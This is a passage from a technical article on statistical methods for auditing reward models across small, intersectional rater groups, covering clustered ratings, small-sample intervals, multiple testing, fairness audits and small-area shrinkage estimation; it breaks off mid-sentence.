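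$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of ratings by it gives the effective sample size. Ten raters who give 400 ratings each, roughly as the ten Indigenous raters in the DICES data did, produce 4,000 ratings. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 399 \times 0.3 = 120.7$, so the 4,000 ratings are equivalent to about 33 independent ones.

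Most of that information comes from each rater's early ratings. If the ten raters had given only ten ratings each, their 100 ratings would have been equivalent to 27 independent ones. One person's ratings can never be equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent ratings, or 3.3 in this case, however many they give. The next table shows how many raters are needed for the equivalent of 350 independent judgments.

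| Ratings per rater | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| 10 | 51 | 67 | 130 |
| 50 | 25 | 42 | 110 |
| 400 | 19 | 36 | 106 |

More ratings per person mainly improve the estimate of those people's preferences. They help show how the same people react to different content, and a reward model needs many prompts anyway. But checking whether ten people are typical of their cell requires more raters.

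The right value of $\rho$ for preference data is uncertain. In DICES, the variation in how harshly raters judge implies a correlation of up to about 0.4 on the model's underlying scale. Choices between two responses may be less correlated, because a rater's general harshness cancels out. Judgments can also be correlated across raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters working under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction, but they note that direct measures of raters' states are usually unavailable. Public datasets often can't be used to estimate $\rho$ because many omit persistent rater identifiers, as *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out.

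Repeated ratings from a language model are limited in the same way. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were typically worth between one and two independent ratings.

Test questions can be clustered too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on math problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the clustering, contained the true score 51% of the time. For software tasks grouped by code repository, the correlation within groups was only about 0.04, so a correlation measured on one kind of data can't be assumed for another.

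Qiu's results also suggest that the usual correction for clustering may fail in cells with one or two raters. This correction estimates the clustering from the sample itself, by resampling whole clusters. With 40 software tasks from two repositories, the corrected intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because a single cluster contains no information about how much clusters differ. Taking the correlation from earlier results on other systems restored coverage to about 95%. An auditor with one rater in a cell would likewise have to take the correlation from raters in other cells.

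### Intervals for tiny cells

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to averages of many observations and makes them roughly normally distributed. In a cell with only a few judgments, the interval can be nonsensical. If the reward model predicts all five of a cell's judgments correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it predicts four of five correctly, the interval extends to 115%.

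*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small samples. The *Wilson interval* calculates the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one, and keeps the candidates that are compatible with the data. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* also checks each candidate against the data, but uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a standard error. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. A simple Bayesian interval first treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the updated distribution is Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$, and the interval contains its middle 95%.

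| 95% interval (%) | 5 of 5 correct | 4 of 5 correct | 60 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100–100 | 45–115 | 50–70 |
| Wilson | 57–100 | 38–96 | 50–69 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 48–100 | 28–99 | 50–70 |
| Bayesian | 54–100 | 36–96 | 50–69 |

With five judgments and a true accuracy of 70%, the normal interval contains the truth only 80% of the time. This is mostly because the model gets all five right 17% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to exactly 100%. The Wilson interval contains the truth 97% of the time. With 100 judgments at the same accuracy, the methods nearly agree. But in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, which covered all levels of accuracy, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, also did badly in small samples.

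None of the intervals in the table accounts for clustering. In simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Five judgments from one rater should therefore have a wider interval than five from different raters.

### What a null result means

Some groups are so small that a test can detect only a very large gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits. If 30% of outcomes in the population are bad, a group of ten needs at least six bad outcomes for the difference to be significant. If 90% are bad, a group with only bad outcomes needs at least 35 members, because a smaller group could too easily get that result by chance.

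With ten judgments from a small group, the reward model that is 70% accurate elsewhere would have to make at least six errors for the gap to be statistically significant, which means a measured accuracy of 40% or less. If its true accuracy for the group were 60%, this would happen only 17% of the time. When it did, the measured gap would be at least 30 points, three times the true gap of 10.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the same limit as the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. It proposes a fairness score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't explain, so a gap whose interval contains zero adds nothing to the score. A score of zero can therefore come from fair treatment or from too little data. Roy and colleagues found that the number of significant results for an attribute correlated only loosely with the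 size of the gap (a rank correlation of 0.56), but more closely (0.78) with the gap divided by the smallest gap the data could detect.

A null result can still rule out a large gap. If the reward model correctly predicts 17 of a cell's 25 independent judgments, its accuracy is 68%, which is far from significantly different from 70%. The Wilson interval runs from 48% to 83%, so the auditor can reasonably exclude a gap of more than about 22 points, but not the 10-point gap that prompted the audit.

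To show that a cell is served about as well as everyone else, the auditor has to reverse the test, as Singh and colleagues suggest for internal audits. The auditor starts by assuming a gap of at least, say, 10 points, and the data have to disprove it. If accuracy is really 70% in both groups, this takes about 330 judgments per group, or 165 from the cell if the comparison group is very large. A five-point margin takes four times as many.

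Merging small groups, the common practice that Herlihy and colleagues described, can reach such numbers but make the results less useful. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, report that an earlier audit of a COVID-19 risk model put Asian and American Indian patients into one group for all races not analyzed separately, and they consider that group's results of little use.

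## Searching many combinations for failures

An auditor who suspects one cell in advance can test it once. Often nobody knows which cell to suspect, so the auditor has to test all of them, and some cells where the model behaves well will appear to fail by chance.

### False alarms among 1,024 cells

Five attributes with four values each define 1,024 combinations, or cells. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly in every cell. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each cell, so testing all of them produces about 51 false alarms. If 20 cells instead fail and the auditor detects 16 of them, the auditor gets about 66 alarms in total, and three quarters of them are false.

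The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to about 0.00005 and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Failures in small cells rarely meet that threshold. In a cell with 25 judgments, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 12 errors, and the corrected test requires 18. If the model's true accuracy in the cell were 40%, the uncorrected test would detect the failure 92% of the time and the corrected test 15%. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 190 judgments when testing a single named cell. With the correction, it takes about 580 per cell, or 590,000 for all 1,024 cells.

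### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

A cell's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus sampling error. The cell with the lowest measurement may perform badly, but sampling error has usually lowered its score too. If true accuracy is 70% in every cell and each cell has 100 judgments, the lowest of the 1,024 measurements will be about 55% on average. With 25 judgments per cell, it will be about 39%. New judgments from that same cell would average 70%.

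Small groups have the largest sampling errors, so they tend to fill the bottom of a ranking by performance. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) looked for the group with the lowest accuracy in each of 18 public datasets. In four datasets, that group had ten or fewer members, and in two it had only two. They also cite earlier work showing that common fairness metrics exaggerate real disparities and indicate disparities where none exist.

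An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the worst cell with one half of the data and measuring it with the other half. That halves the judgments available for each step, which is a problem for rare cells because they have few to begin with.

### Unfairness that one-attribute checks miss

Checking only one attribute at a time would keep the number of tests small but miss some failures. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that approves all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but either 0% or 100% for each combination of race and gender. In the terms used earlier, both main effects are zero and the interaction is as large as it can be.

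The problem also arises unintentionally. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study found that common methods for making models fairer often equalized results for single attributes but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues therefore apply a limit to every group in a large collection. For a group $g$, they require

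$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma$$

where $\alpha(g)$ is the group's share of the population, $\beta(g)$ is the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. The collection has to be limited in advance to groups with a reasonably simple description. Otherwise a critic could always define a group as "the people the system got wrong" and find a violation.

The audit takes each person's attributes and the system's decision about them, and returns either a group for which the system violates the fairness standard or a verdict that the system is fair. It trains a second model to predict the decisions from the attributes alone. If the second model predicts better than simple guessing, the people it singles out are a group that the system treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is as hard as a learning problem with no known fast solution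 in the worst case. This difficulty matters little for 1,024 cells, which a computer can check one by one, but 30 yes-or-no attributes define over a billion cells. In practice, Kearns and colleagues search with ordinary regression.

They also built the audit into training. In each round, an "auditor" finds the group with the worst fairness violation, and a "learner" adjusts the model to reduce it. They tested this by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. The data had 18 protected attributes, mostly related to race. The results ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. Always guessing "low crime" gives 30% error. They measured everything on the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the fairness would carry over to new communities.

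The factor $\alpha$, a group's share of the population, makes the test weak for rare combinations. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate overall but 30% accurate for a cell with 0.1% of the population. The accuracy gap times $\alpha$ is $0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.0004$. A one-point gap for a group with half the population gives 0.005, over 12 times as much. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model could be wrong about every pair in any cell smaller than 1% of the population and still pass. Kearns and colleagues include $\alpha$ because estimates of the gap alone are very noisy in a small group, while the gap times the group's share can be estimated well for all groups at once.

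### Correcting predictions group by group

A reward model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. When it gives response A a 73% chance, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated, within a tolerance, for every group in a large collection and at every predicted probability.

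A lender could make its predictions calibrated for a poor community by predicting the community's average repayment rate for every member, but this would underrate members who were more likely than average to repay. Multicalibration prevents this if its collection of groups includes one that picks out those members, because the predictions must then be calibrated for that group too.

The method starts with any set of predictions and labeled outcomes. It finds a group and a prediction level where the two differ, shifts those predictions to match the outcomes, and repeats until no large difference is left. Suppose older rural raters choose A only 50% of the time when the model predicts 73%. The method changes those predictions to 50%. If they cover 2% of all comparisons, the average squared error falls by $0.02 \times 0.23^2$, or about 0.001. Average squared error can't start above 1 or end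 below 0, so the process must stop after fewer than 1,000 corrections of this size. Because each correction reduces error, multicalibration sacrifices almost no overall accuracy.

The corrections can also fit chance results. It can be hard to tell whether a group that did better than predicted was overlooked or lucky, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect only groups that are identifiable from the data beforehand and large enough to measure. They also limit how much the corrections can depend on any one person's record, because each correction affects which disagreement the method checks next.

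Leaving out constants, the number of labeled examples needed is

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups, $\alpha$ is now the tolerance for miscalibration, and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 16 equal cells to 1,024 multiplies the logarithm by 2.5 but the factor for group size by 512, so shrinking the groups matters far more than adding to their number. An empty cell has no minimum share, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

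### Bounds and flags for many groups at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) distinguishes *certifying* a group, which means showing that the model performs well enough for it, from *flagging* a group, which means reporting a likely failure. Both procedures need only held-out predictions and outcomes, a list of groups and a measure of performance.

To certify groups, the auditor computes a margin of error that holds for all of them together. The auditor draws several hundred new datasets from the original by sampling records with replacement, and for each one records the largest change in any group's result. A margin that covers this change in 95% of the datasets should cover every group's error with about 95% confidence. When groups overlap, this margin is narrower than one from a Bonferroni correction, because the results for overlapping groups,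 such as older women and older people, tend to err in the same direction.

Small groups are a problem here too, because their results vary so much that they would force a very wide margin on every group. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale each group's error by the group's size, but only down to a chosen minimum share of the data (1% in their examples). If larger groups determine the margin, a cell with 0.1% of the data gets a margin about 30 times wider than ideal scaling would give, which is too wide to be useful. In their simulations, bounds with a nominal 90% confidence held for all groups 82–84% of the time with 100 records and 88–91% with 1,600.

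When flagging groups, they accept some false alarms and control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the groups' p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ groups and a target rate of 10%, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.10 \times k/m$, and flags the first $k$ groups. A cell is easier to flag when many others also fail. Among 1,024 cells, a cell flagged alone needs a p-value below about 0.0001, but if 50 are flagged, the largest of their p-values can be about 0.005.

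They applied this to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, using records of 6,781 defendants. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. Earlier work had reported a disparity by race. This audit flagged the younger African-American groups and nearly every other group under 25, so age was also important.

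The guarantee for flags assumes that no group's share is close to zero, so it is weakest for rare cells. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) mentions a method by Gao and Gronsbell that could help when labels are scarce by filling in missing outcomes with calibrated predictions. But in a rare cell, those predictions would depend mostly on data from people outside it.

### Switching tests for tiny groups

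In the method of Ferrara and colleagues, the test depends on the amount of data. The auditor counts good and bad outcomes inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor compares the two rates with an ordinary large-sample test. Otherwise, the auditor starts from a flat prior over the four probabilities, updates it with the counts, and draws many plausible values of the gap between the rates. The auditor then reports a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

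Suppose a reward model makes 13 errors in a cell's 25 judgments and is wrong 30% of the time elsewhere. Both counts in the cell are below 30, so the auditor uses the Bayesian test. The test estimates that the error rate is about 3 to 40 percentage points higher in the cell than elsewhere, and reports a violation.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points over 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. They also found that no single cutoff on Kearns and colleagues' measure separated the significant disparities from the rest.

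The method adjusts each test to its group's size, but it tests every group separately. If all 1,024 cells had 25 judgments and a true error rate of 30%, about 18 of them would have 13 or more errors by chance. The auditor would still need to correct for the number of cells, which would take away most of the remaining statistical power of the tests on tiny cells.

### Measuring the largest gap

Some auditors want one number for the whole system. *Differential fairness* compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a good outcome:

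$$\epsilon = \ln\frac{\max_s \mu_s}{\min_s \mu_s}$$

where $\mu_s$ is the rate in cell $s$. Equal rates give zero, and a lowest rate that is 80% of the highest gives 0.22. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, prove that a limit on $\epsilon$ for full combinations also holds for each attribute alone. A broader group's rate is an average of its cells' rates, so it can't be more extreme than all of them.

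They compare three ways to estimate $\epsilon$. The simplest adds a few imaginary outcomes to each cell before calculating its rate, so that no rate is exactly zero. The bootstrap repeats that calculation on resampled datasets and averages the results. The Bayesian method starts with a prior for each cell's rate, updates it with that cell's data, and averages $\epsilon$ over many random draws.

In the simulation, one of six groups had only 5% of the data, and the highest and lowest rates were 95% and 5%, so the true $\epsilon$ was 2.94. All three methods approached that value as the dataset grew. The Bayesian estimate had the smallest average squared error at every size, and its intervals were generally narrower than the bootstrap's in small datasets. The bootstrap does worse because some resampled datasets contain nobody from the rare group, so the imaginary outcomes alone determine that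 group's rate. This happens about 13% of the time when the original data has two members of the group.

Estimating $\epsilon$ is harder with many cells than with six groups. With 1,024 cells, 100 judgments each and a true accuracy of 70% everywhere, the measured accuracies of the best and worst cells would be about 84% and 55%. The simple estimate of $\epsilon$ would be about 0.43 when the true value is zero. The Bayesian version would be even further off with a separate weak prior for each cell, because each random draw adds more noise before the formula compares the highest and lowest values.

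Morina and colleagues also audited a model that predicts income from American census data, and estimated an $\epsilon$ of about 8.1 for false positives. That means one group's rate was over 3,000 times another's, so the lower rate must have been below 0.04%. A few hundred people are too few to establish a rate that low.

### Should a metric discount small groups?

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that discounting small groups, though statistically convenient, is morally wrong. Their first requirement, *minimal justice*, is that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Kearns and colleagues' measure can violate this requirement because it permits larger gaps for smaller groups, and disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in data.

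They also require a metric to consistently apply the idea of fairness it is based on. They object to a proposal by Molina and Loiseau that requires equality but allows severe discrimination if it affects few enough people.

Their last requirement, about incentives, is that collecting more data about a group should not by itself make a model look less fair. Suppose accuracy is 15% for a group and 85% overall. If the group has 1% of the data, Kearns and colleagues' measure is $0.01 \times 0.70 = 0.007$. If the developer collects more data until the group has 20%, the measure rises to 0.14, even though the model treats the group the same. Himmelreich and colleagues saw this rise for most small groups in four datasets. A developer could avoid the problem by using the group's share of the population instead of its share of the sample, but the lower standard for small groups would remain.

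They propose replacing equality with a minimum level of performance for everyone, in two versions. The "optimist" presumes that the model is adequate and looks at the upper end of each group's confidence interval. The "pessimist" presumes that it is inadequate and looks at the lower end. In both cases the group with the lowest bound determines the model's score. Here are the bounds for two cells with the same measured accuracy:

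| Judgments in the cell | Measured accuracy | Optimist's bound | Pessimist's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68% | 83% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 70% | 66% |

The optimist's rule with a required accuracy of 75% passes the small cell and fails the large one, which gives a developer a reason not to collect more data. The pessimist's rule with a required accuracy of 60% does the reverse, so more data can only help a developer whose model is good enough.

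Himmelreich and colleagues found that, across their 18 datasets, even the optimist's score tended to rise with more data. But the extra data also went into training, and they measured accuracy partly on the records used for training, so this is weak evidence that the incentive problem is harmless.

Another advantage of the pessimist's rule in a large search is that it needs no Bonferroni correction. A model passes only if every cell passes, and a cell whose true accuracy is below the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a good model is also likely to fail unless each cell has many judgments. If true accuracy is 70% in all 1,024 cells and the requirement is 60%, each cell needs roughly 500 judgments for the model to have a 50% chance of passing. In one dataset, a group had only one member, and the formula gave it a lower bound of −11% accuracy.

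The pessimist's rule suits a developer who claims that a model works for everyone, since the developer then has the burden of proof. Sorting cells into certified, flagged and undetermined is more useful for directing further work than a pass or fail. Most rare cells will be undetermined, and reporting them that way avoids implying that the model works or fails on them.

### Auditing a reward model

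Cherian and Candès's flagging procedure can be adapted to preference data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 held-out comparisons, each with the rater's identifier and five-attribute profile. An error is a pair in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and the overall error rate is 30%. The developer wants to find groups with an error rate more than 5 percentage points above that.

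The list should include broad groups as well as cells that specify every attribute, because a failure among all older rural raters is easier to detect than the same failure split across dozens of cells. Each of the five attributes can take one of four values or be left open, which gives $5^5 - 1 = 3{,}124$ groups. The developer calculates each group's error rate, estimates its standard error by resampling, and tests whether the excess is more than 5 points. The resampling should draw raters and keep all of each rater's judgments together, since one person's judgments tend to be correlated.

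Three of the results might look like this, assuming 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same person:

| Group | Raters | Comparisons | Error rate | P-value, ignoring raters | P-value, allowing for raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,000 | 20,000 | 33% | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Older, rural | 100 | 2,000 | 40% | 0.000003 | 0.004 |
| Older, rural, second-language | 3 | 60 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

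With a false discovery rate of 10%, a group flagged on its own needs a p-value below 0.00003. The older rural group would easily meet that threshold if the developer ignored differences between raters. If the developer accounts for them, the group qualifies only if about 115 groups pass together. The smallest group has the highest error rate but the weakest evidence. Even its p-value of 0.09 overstates the evidence, because three raters are too few to reliably estimate how much raters differ.

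A sensible next step is to recruit new raters from a short list of groups that the first search flagged. If the list has 20 groups and the developer uses only the new judgments, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 instead of 0.000016. The first search then only determines where to recruit, so its inflated error rates don't carry over to the new tests.

### When the correct answer is a human judgment

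Researchers tested most of these methods on recorded outcomes, such as a person's income or whether they were arrested again. In preference data, an "error" means only that the reward model disagreed with a rater, so the model may not be wrong on a flagged combination.

People in a cell may disagree. If they split 60/40 on every pair, even a perfect model that gives one ranking for the whole cell will be wrong 40% of the time. An audit that compares error rates across cells could flag this one just because its members disagree more. Calibration is a fairer test, because a model that predicts a 60/40 split is correct. To tell disagreement from model failure, the developer needs several raters from the same cell to judge the same pairs.

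The choice of label can also hide a failure. In the earlier example, people in a cell with 1% of the data chose response B 90% of the time, and most others chose A. If the developer replaces individual choices with the majority's choice, a reward model that always prefers A will show no errors in any cell, even though it disagrees with 90% of the choices people made in the 1% cell. The audit therefore has to keep individual judgments, and the developer has to decide whose judgments count.

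If young raters judge responses written for a 78-year-old, a low error rate shows that the model agrees with those raters about what a 78-year-old needs. Multicalibration would match the model more closely to the raters' guesses. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address unfairness in the data itself.

Some questions, like the earlier one about a drug dose, have a correct answer whatever raters prefer. The developer should check answers to these questions against evidence and leave the questions out of an audit of preferences. Otherwise, a reward model that favors the correct answer will appear to fail in any cell whose raters prefer a wrong one.

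## Borrowing data across groups to measure a small one

Auditors who judge each cell only on its own data can't reach a conclusion about most rare cells. Survey statisticians face the same problem when a national survey reaches only a handful of people in each small town. Their solution, *small-area estimation*, is a form of partial pooling. Its standard model, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places, applies equally to cells of users or raters.

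### A weighted average of two estimates

A *direct estimate* uses only a cell's own data. Suppose a reward model ranks 50% of pairs correctly in a cell with 25 judgments. The sampling variance $d$ is $0.5 \times 0.5/25 = 0.01$, which means a standard error of 10 points. Suppose also that a regression on all the cells, such as an additive model of age, location and language, predicts 70% for this one. The Fay–Herriot model describes how the two figures relate to the truth:

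$$y_i = \theta_i + e_i \qquad\qquad \theta_i = p_i + v_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the direct estimate for cell $i$, $\theta_i$ is its true value and $p_i$ is its prediction. The sampling error $e_i$ has variance $d_i$. The term $v_i$ is the difference between the cell's true value and its prediction, and has the same variance $s^2$ for every cell. The model treats $e_i$ and $v_i$ as normally distributed.

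If the auditor gives the direct estimate a weight of $w$ and the prediction the rest, the expected squared error is $w^2 d + (1-w)^2 s^2$. This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+d}$$

Suppose true values typically differ from their predictions by 5 percentage points, so that $s^2 = 0.0025$. The weight on the cell's own score is then $0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2$, and the estimate is $0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.66$. This pull from 50% toward 70% is called *shrinkage*, and it weakens as the cell gets more data. The table shows this effect for a cell that keeps scoring 50%, with typical errors in percentage points.

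| Judgments | Weight on own data | Estimate | Error of direct estimate | Error of prediction | Error of combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | – | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 66% | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 54% | 2.5 | 5 | 2.2 |

With 25 judgments, the combined estimate is more than twice as accurate as the direct estimate but only slightly more accurate than the prediction alone. Its accuracy in a rare cell therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of the prediction.

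When the prediction comes from an additive model, $v_i$ is the cell's interaction and $s$ is the typical size of an interaction. The auditor can estimate $s$ from all the cells together, which Homan and colleagues did not do in their model. If every cell has 25 judgments and the direct estimates scatter around their predictions with a variance of 0.0125, 0.01 of that variance comes from sampling and the remaining 0.0025 from interactions.

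This subtraction is fairly reliable with 1,024 cells. With 32 cells, it would give zero or less about 22% of the time, even though the true $s$ is 5 points. The usual formula then sets $s^2$ to zero, so each cell's estimate equals its prediction. The method also assumes that interactions are as large in rare cells as in common ones, and rare cells have too little data to check this.

Shrinkage corrects the exaggeration from picking out the worst cell. In the earlier example, true accuracy was 70% everywhere, but the lowest measured accuracy among 1,024 cells with 25 judgments each was about 39%. Those cells would vary no more than expected from sampling noise, so the estimate of $s^2$ would be close to zero and shrinkage would bring the worst cell's estimate close to 70%.

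The idea is older than the Fay–Herriot model. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reviews a result that James and Stein published in 1961. When someone estimates three or more averages at once, a suitable amount of shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than using the separate sample averages. This holds whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. But the guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for any one group can get worse.

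### When a cell really is unusual

Suppose the reward model's true accuracy in the example cell is 50%. With 25 judgments, the shrunken estimate will average 66%, which understates the 20-point shortfall by 16 points. With 400 judgments, it will understate the shortfall by 4 points.

The model's 95% interval for the cell is also misleading. It runs from 57% to 75% and misses the true value of 50%, while the ordinary direct interval runs from 30% to 70%. The model's interval would include 50% only if the reward model got three or fewer of the 25 pairs right, and the chance of that is less than one in 10,000.

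The model makes this confident mistake because it assumes such cells are extremely rare. If departures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, only about one cell in 30,000 is 20 or more points below its prediction. Under that assumption, 66% is the right estimate, since most cells that measure 50% on 25 judgments are ordinary cells whose samples came out low by chance. Real interactions may include more extreme cases. In *Gender Shades*, the Face++ system's error rate for darker-skinned women was nearly 30 points above the additive forecast.

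Hoff (2022) explains in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* that empirical Bayes intervals contain the truth 95% of the time on average across groups, but their coverage for one group falls toward zero as that group gets further from the others. Hoff adds that the outlying groups are often the ones of most concern, such as counties whose houses have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. According to *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018), coverage is exactly 95% at only two possible true values. It is higher for groups close to their predictions and lower for groups far from them.

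An alternative interval borrows data and still covers every group 95% of the time. An ordinary 95% interval contains every candidate value that a 5% test does not reject, and the test divides its 5% risk of error equally between estimates that are too high and too low. The alternative uses the other groups' data to divide the risk unequally. Each test still has a 5% risk, so if the other groups' data predict a group poorly, its interval becomes wider but its coverage doesn't fall. Hoff applied this to radon measurements from 916 houses in 82 Minnesota counties. The new intervals were narrower in 77 counties, and the ordinary ones were 30% wider on average. The coverage guarantee assumes that measurements within a county are normally distributed, which is a poor description of five right-or-wrong judgments.

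Another remedy changes the assumed distribution of departures from the prediction. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, point out that the standard model shrinks an area that truly differs from its prediction by the same fraction as one that only appears to differ because of noise. They replace the normal distribution with the horseshoe prior, which Maurer and colleagues also used for rater attributes. Each cell gets its own variance, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few cells can depart far from their predictions. They prove that for a cell with a very clear departure, the remaining shrinkage is only about $2d$ divided by the gap between the direct estimate and the prediction.

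With 400 judgments, the example cell is eight standard errors below its prediction. The heavy-tailed prior then shrinks the estimate toward the prediction by about $2 \times 0.000625/0.20$, or 0.6 points, giving 51% instead of 54%. With 25 judgments, the cell is only two standard errors below. About 23 of the 1,024 cells would measure that low by chance even if every cell's true rate matched its prediction. A heavy-tailed prior therefore reduces shrinkage for an unusual cell only when the cell has enough data to distinguish its difference from chance.

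Bhadra and Polson also show that the best method depends on how the true values vary across groups. They analyzed lip cancer rates in Scottish districts, where risk varies smoothly across the map. A model that pools neighboring districts best predicted rates in districts left out of the fit, but the horseshoe model was better at identifying exceptional districts. An auditor looking for failures may therefore prefer a different method from an auditor who wants the smallest average error.

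An extreme cell can also spoil the estimates for ordinary cells, as *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) describes. Suppose one of 32 cells, each with 25 judgments, is 40 points below its prediction. That one cell raises the expected estimate of $s^2$ from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The weight on each cell's own data then rises from 0.20 to 0.43, so the other cells borrow less than they should. As the outlier becomes more extreme, borrowing stops altogether.

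Shrunken estimates can still help an auditor decide where to look. Before any judgments from the example cell, the model gives a 2.3% chance that accuracy there is below 60%. After 25 judgments with 50% accuracy, that chance is 9%. This fourfold rise in the chance of a serious failure is a good reason to recruit more raters from the cell, even though the shrunken estimate is 66%. Because that estimate can look reassuring on its own, the auditor should report the direct estimate and the number of judgments next to it.

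### Predicting a cell from its attributes

The simplest prediction for a cell is the average of all cells. Herlihy and colleagues use the cell's attributes as well, in a method they call structured regression. They give the regression one indicator for each attribute value and another for each full cell. In the diabetes data, this makes 10 indicators for single values of race, age and gender and 32 for their combinations. They also add seven explanatory variables, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. The method then chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimize

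$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sigma^2}\left(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $n_i$ is the cell's number of records, $x_i$ lists its indicators and other variables, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single record. The last term is the *lasso* penalty, which pulls coefficients toward zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the method returns the direct estimates. With a very large $\lambda$, it returns one average for everyone. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation: they repeatedly fit the model to nine tenths of the data and test it on the rest.

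If the other coefficients stay fixed, the lasso reduces a small cell's departure from its prediction by a fixed amount, $\lambda\sigma^2/2n_i$, whereas the Fay–Herriot formula reduces it by a fixed fraction. In the running example, let $\sigma^2$ be 0.25 and $\lambda$ be 40. With 25 judgments the reduction is 20 points, so the whole departure disappears and the estimate is 70%. With 400 judgments the reduction is 1.25 points, and the estimate is 51%.

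To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of the hospital records to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. They treated the remaining 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew 20 evaluation sets of 5,000 from them. Structured regression gave much more accurate estimates than the direct method, especially for groups of 25 or fewer patients. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower, with about the right coverage. Narrowing the direct method's intervals by 20% would take roughly 56% more data.

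Two simpler methods did about as well on average error. One was a version of the James–Stein estimator, and the other was the Fay–Herriot formula using one average as the prediction for every cell. So most of the improvement on these data came from pooling, and the attributes added little. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for these two methods, which is one reason they prefer regression.

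Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build the attributes into the prior instead. For a cell with sex $j$ and age group $k$, the prior is

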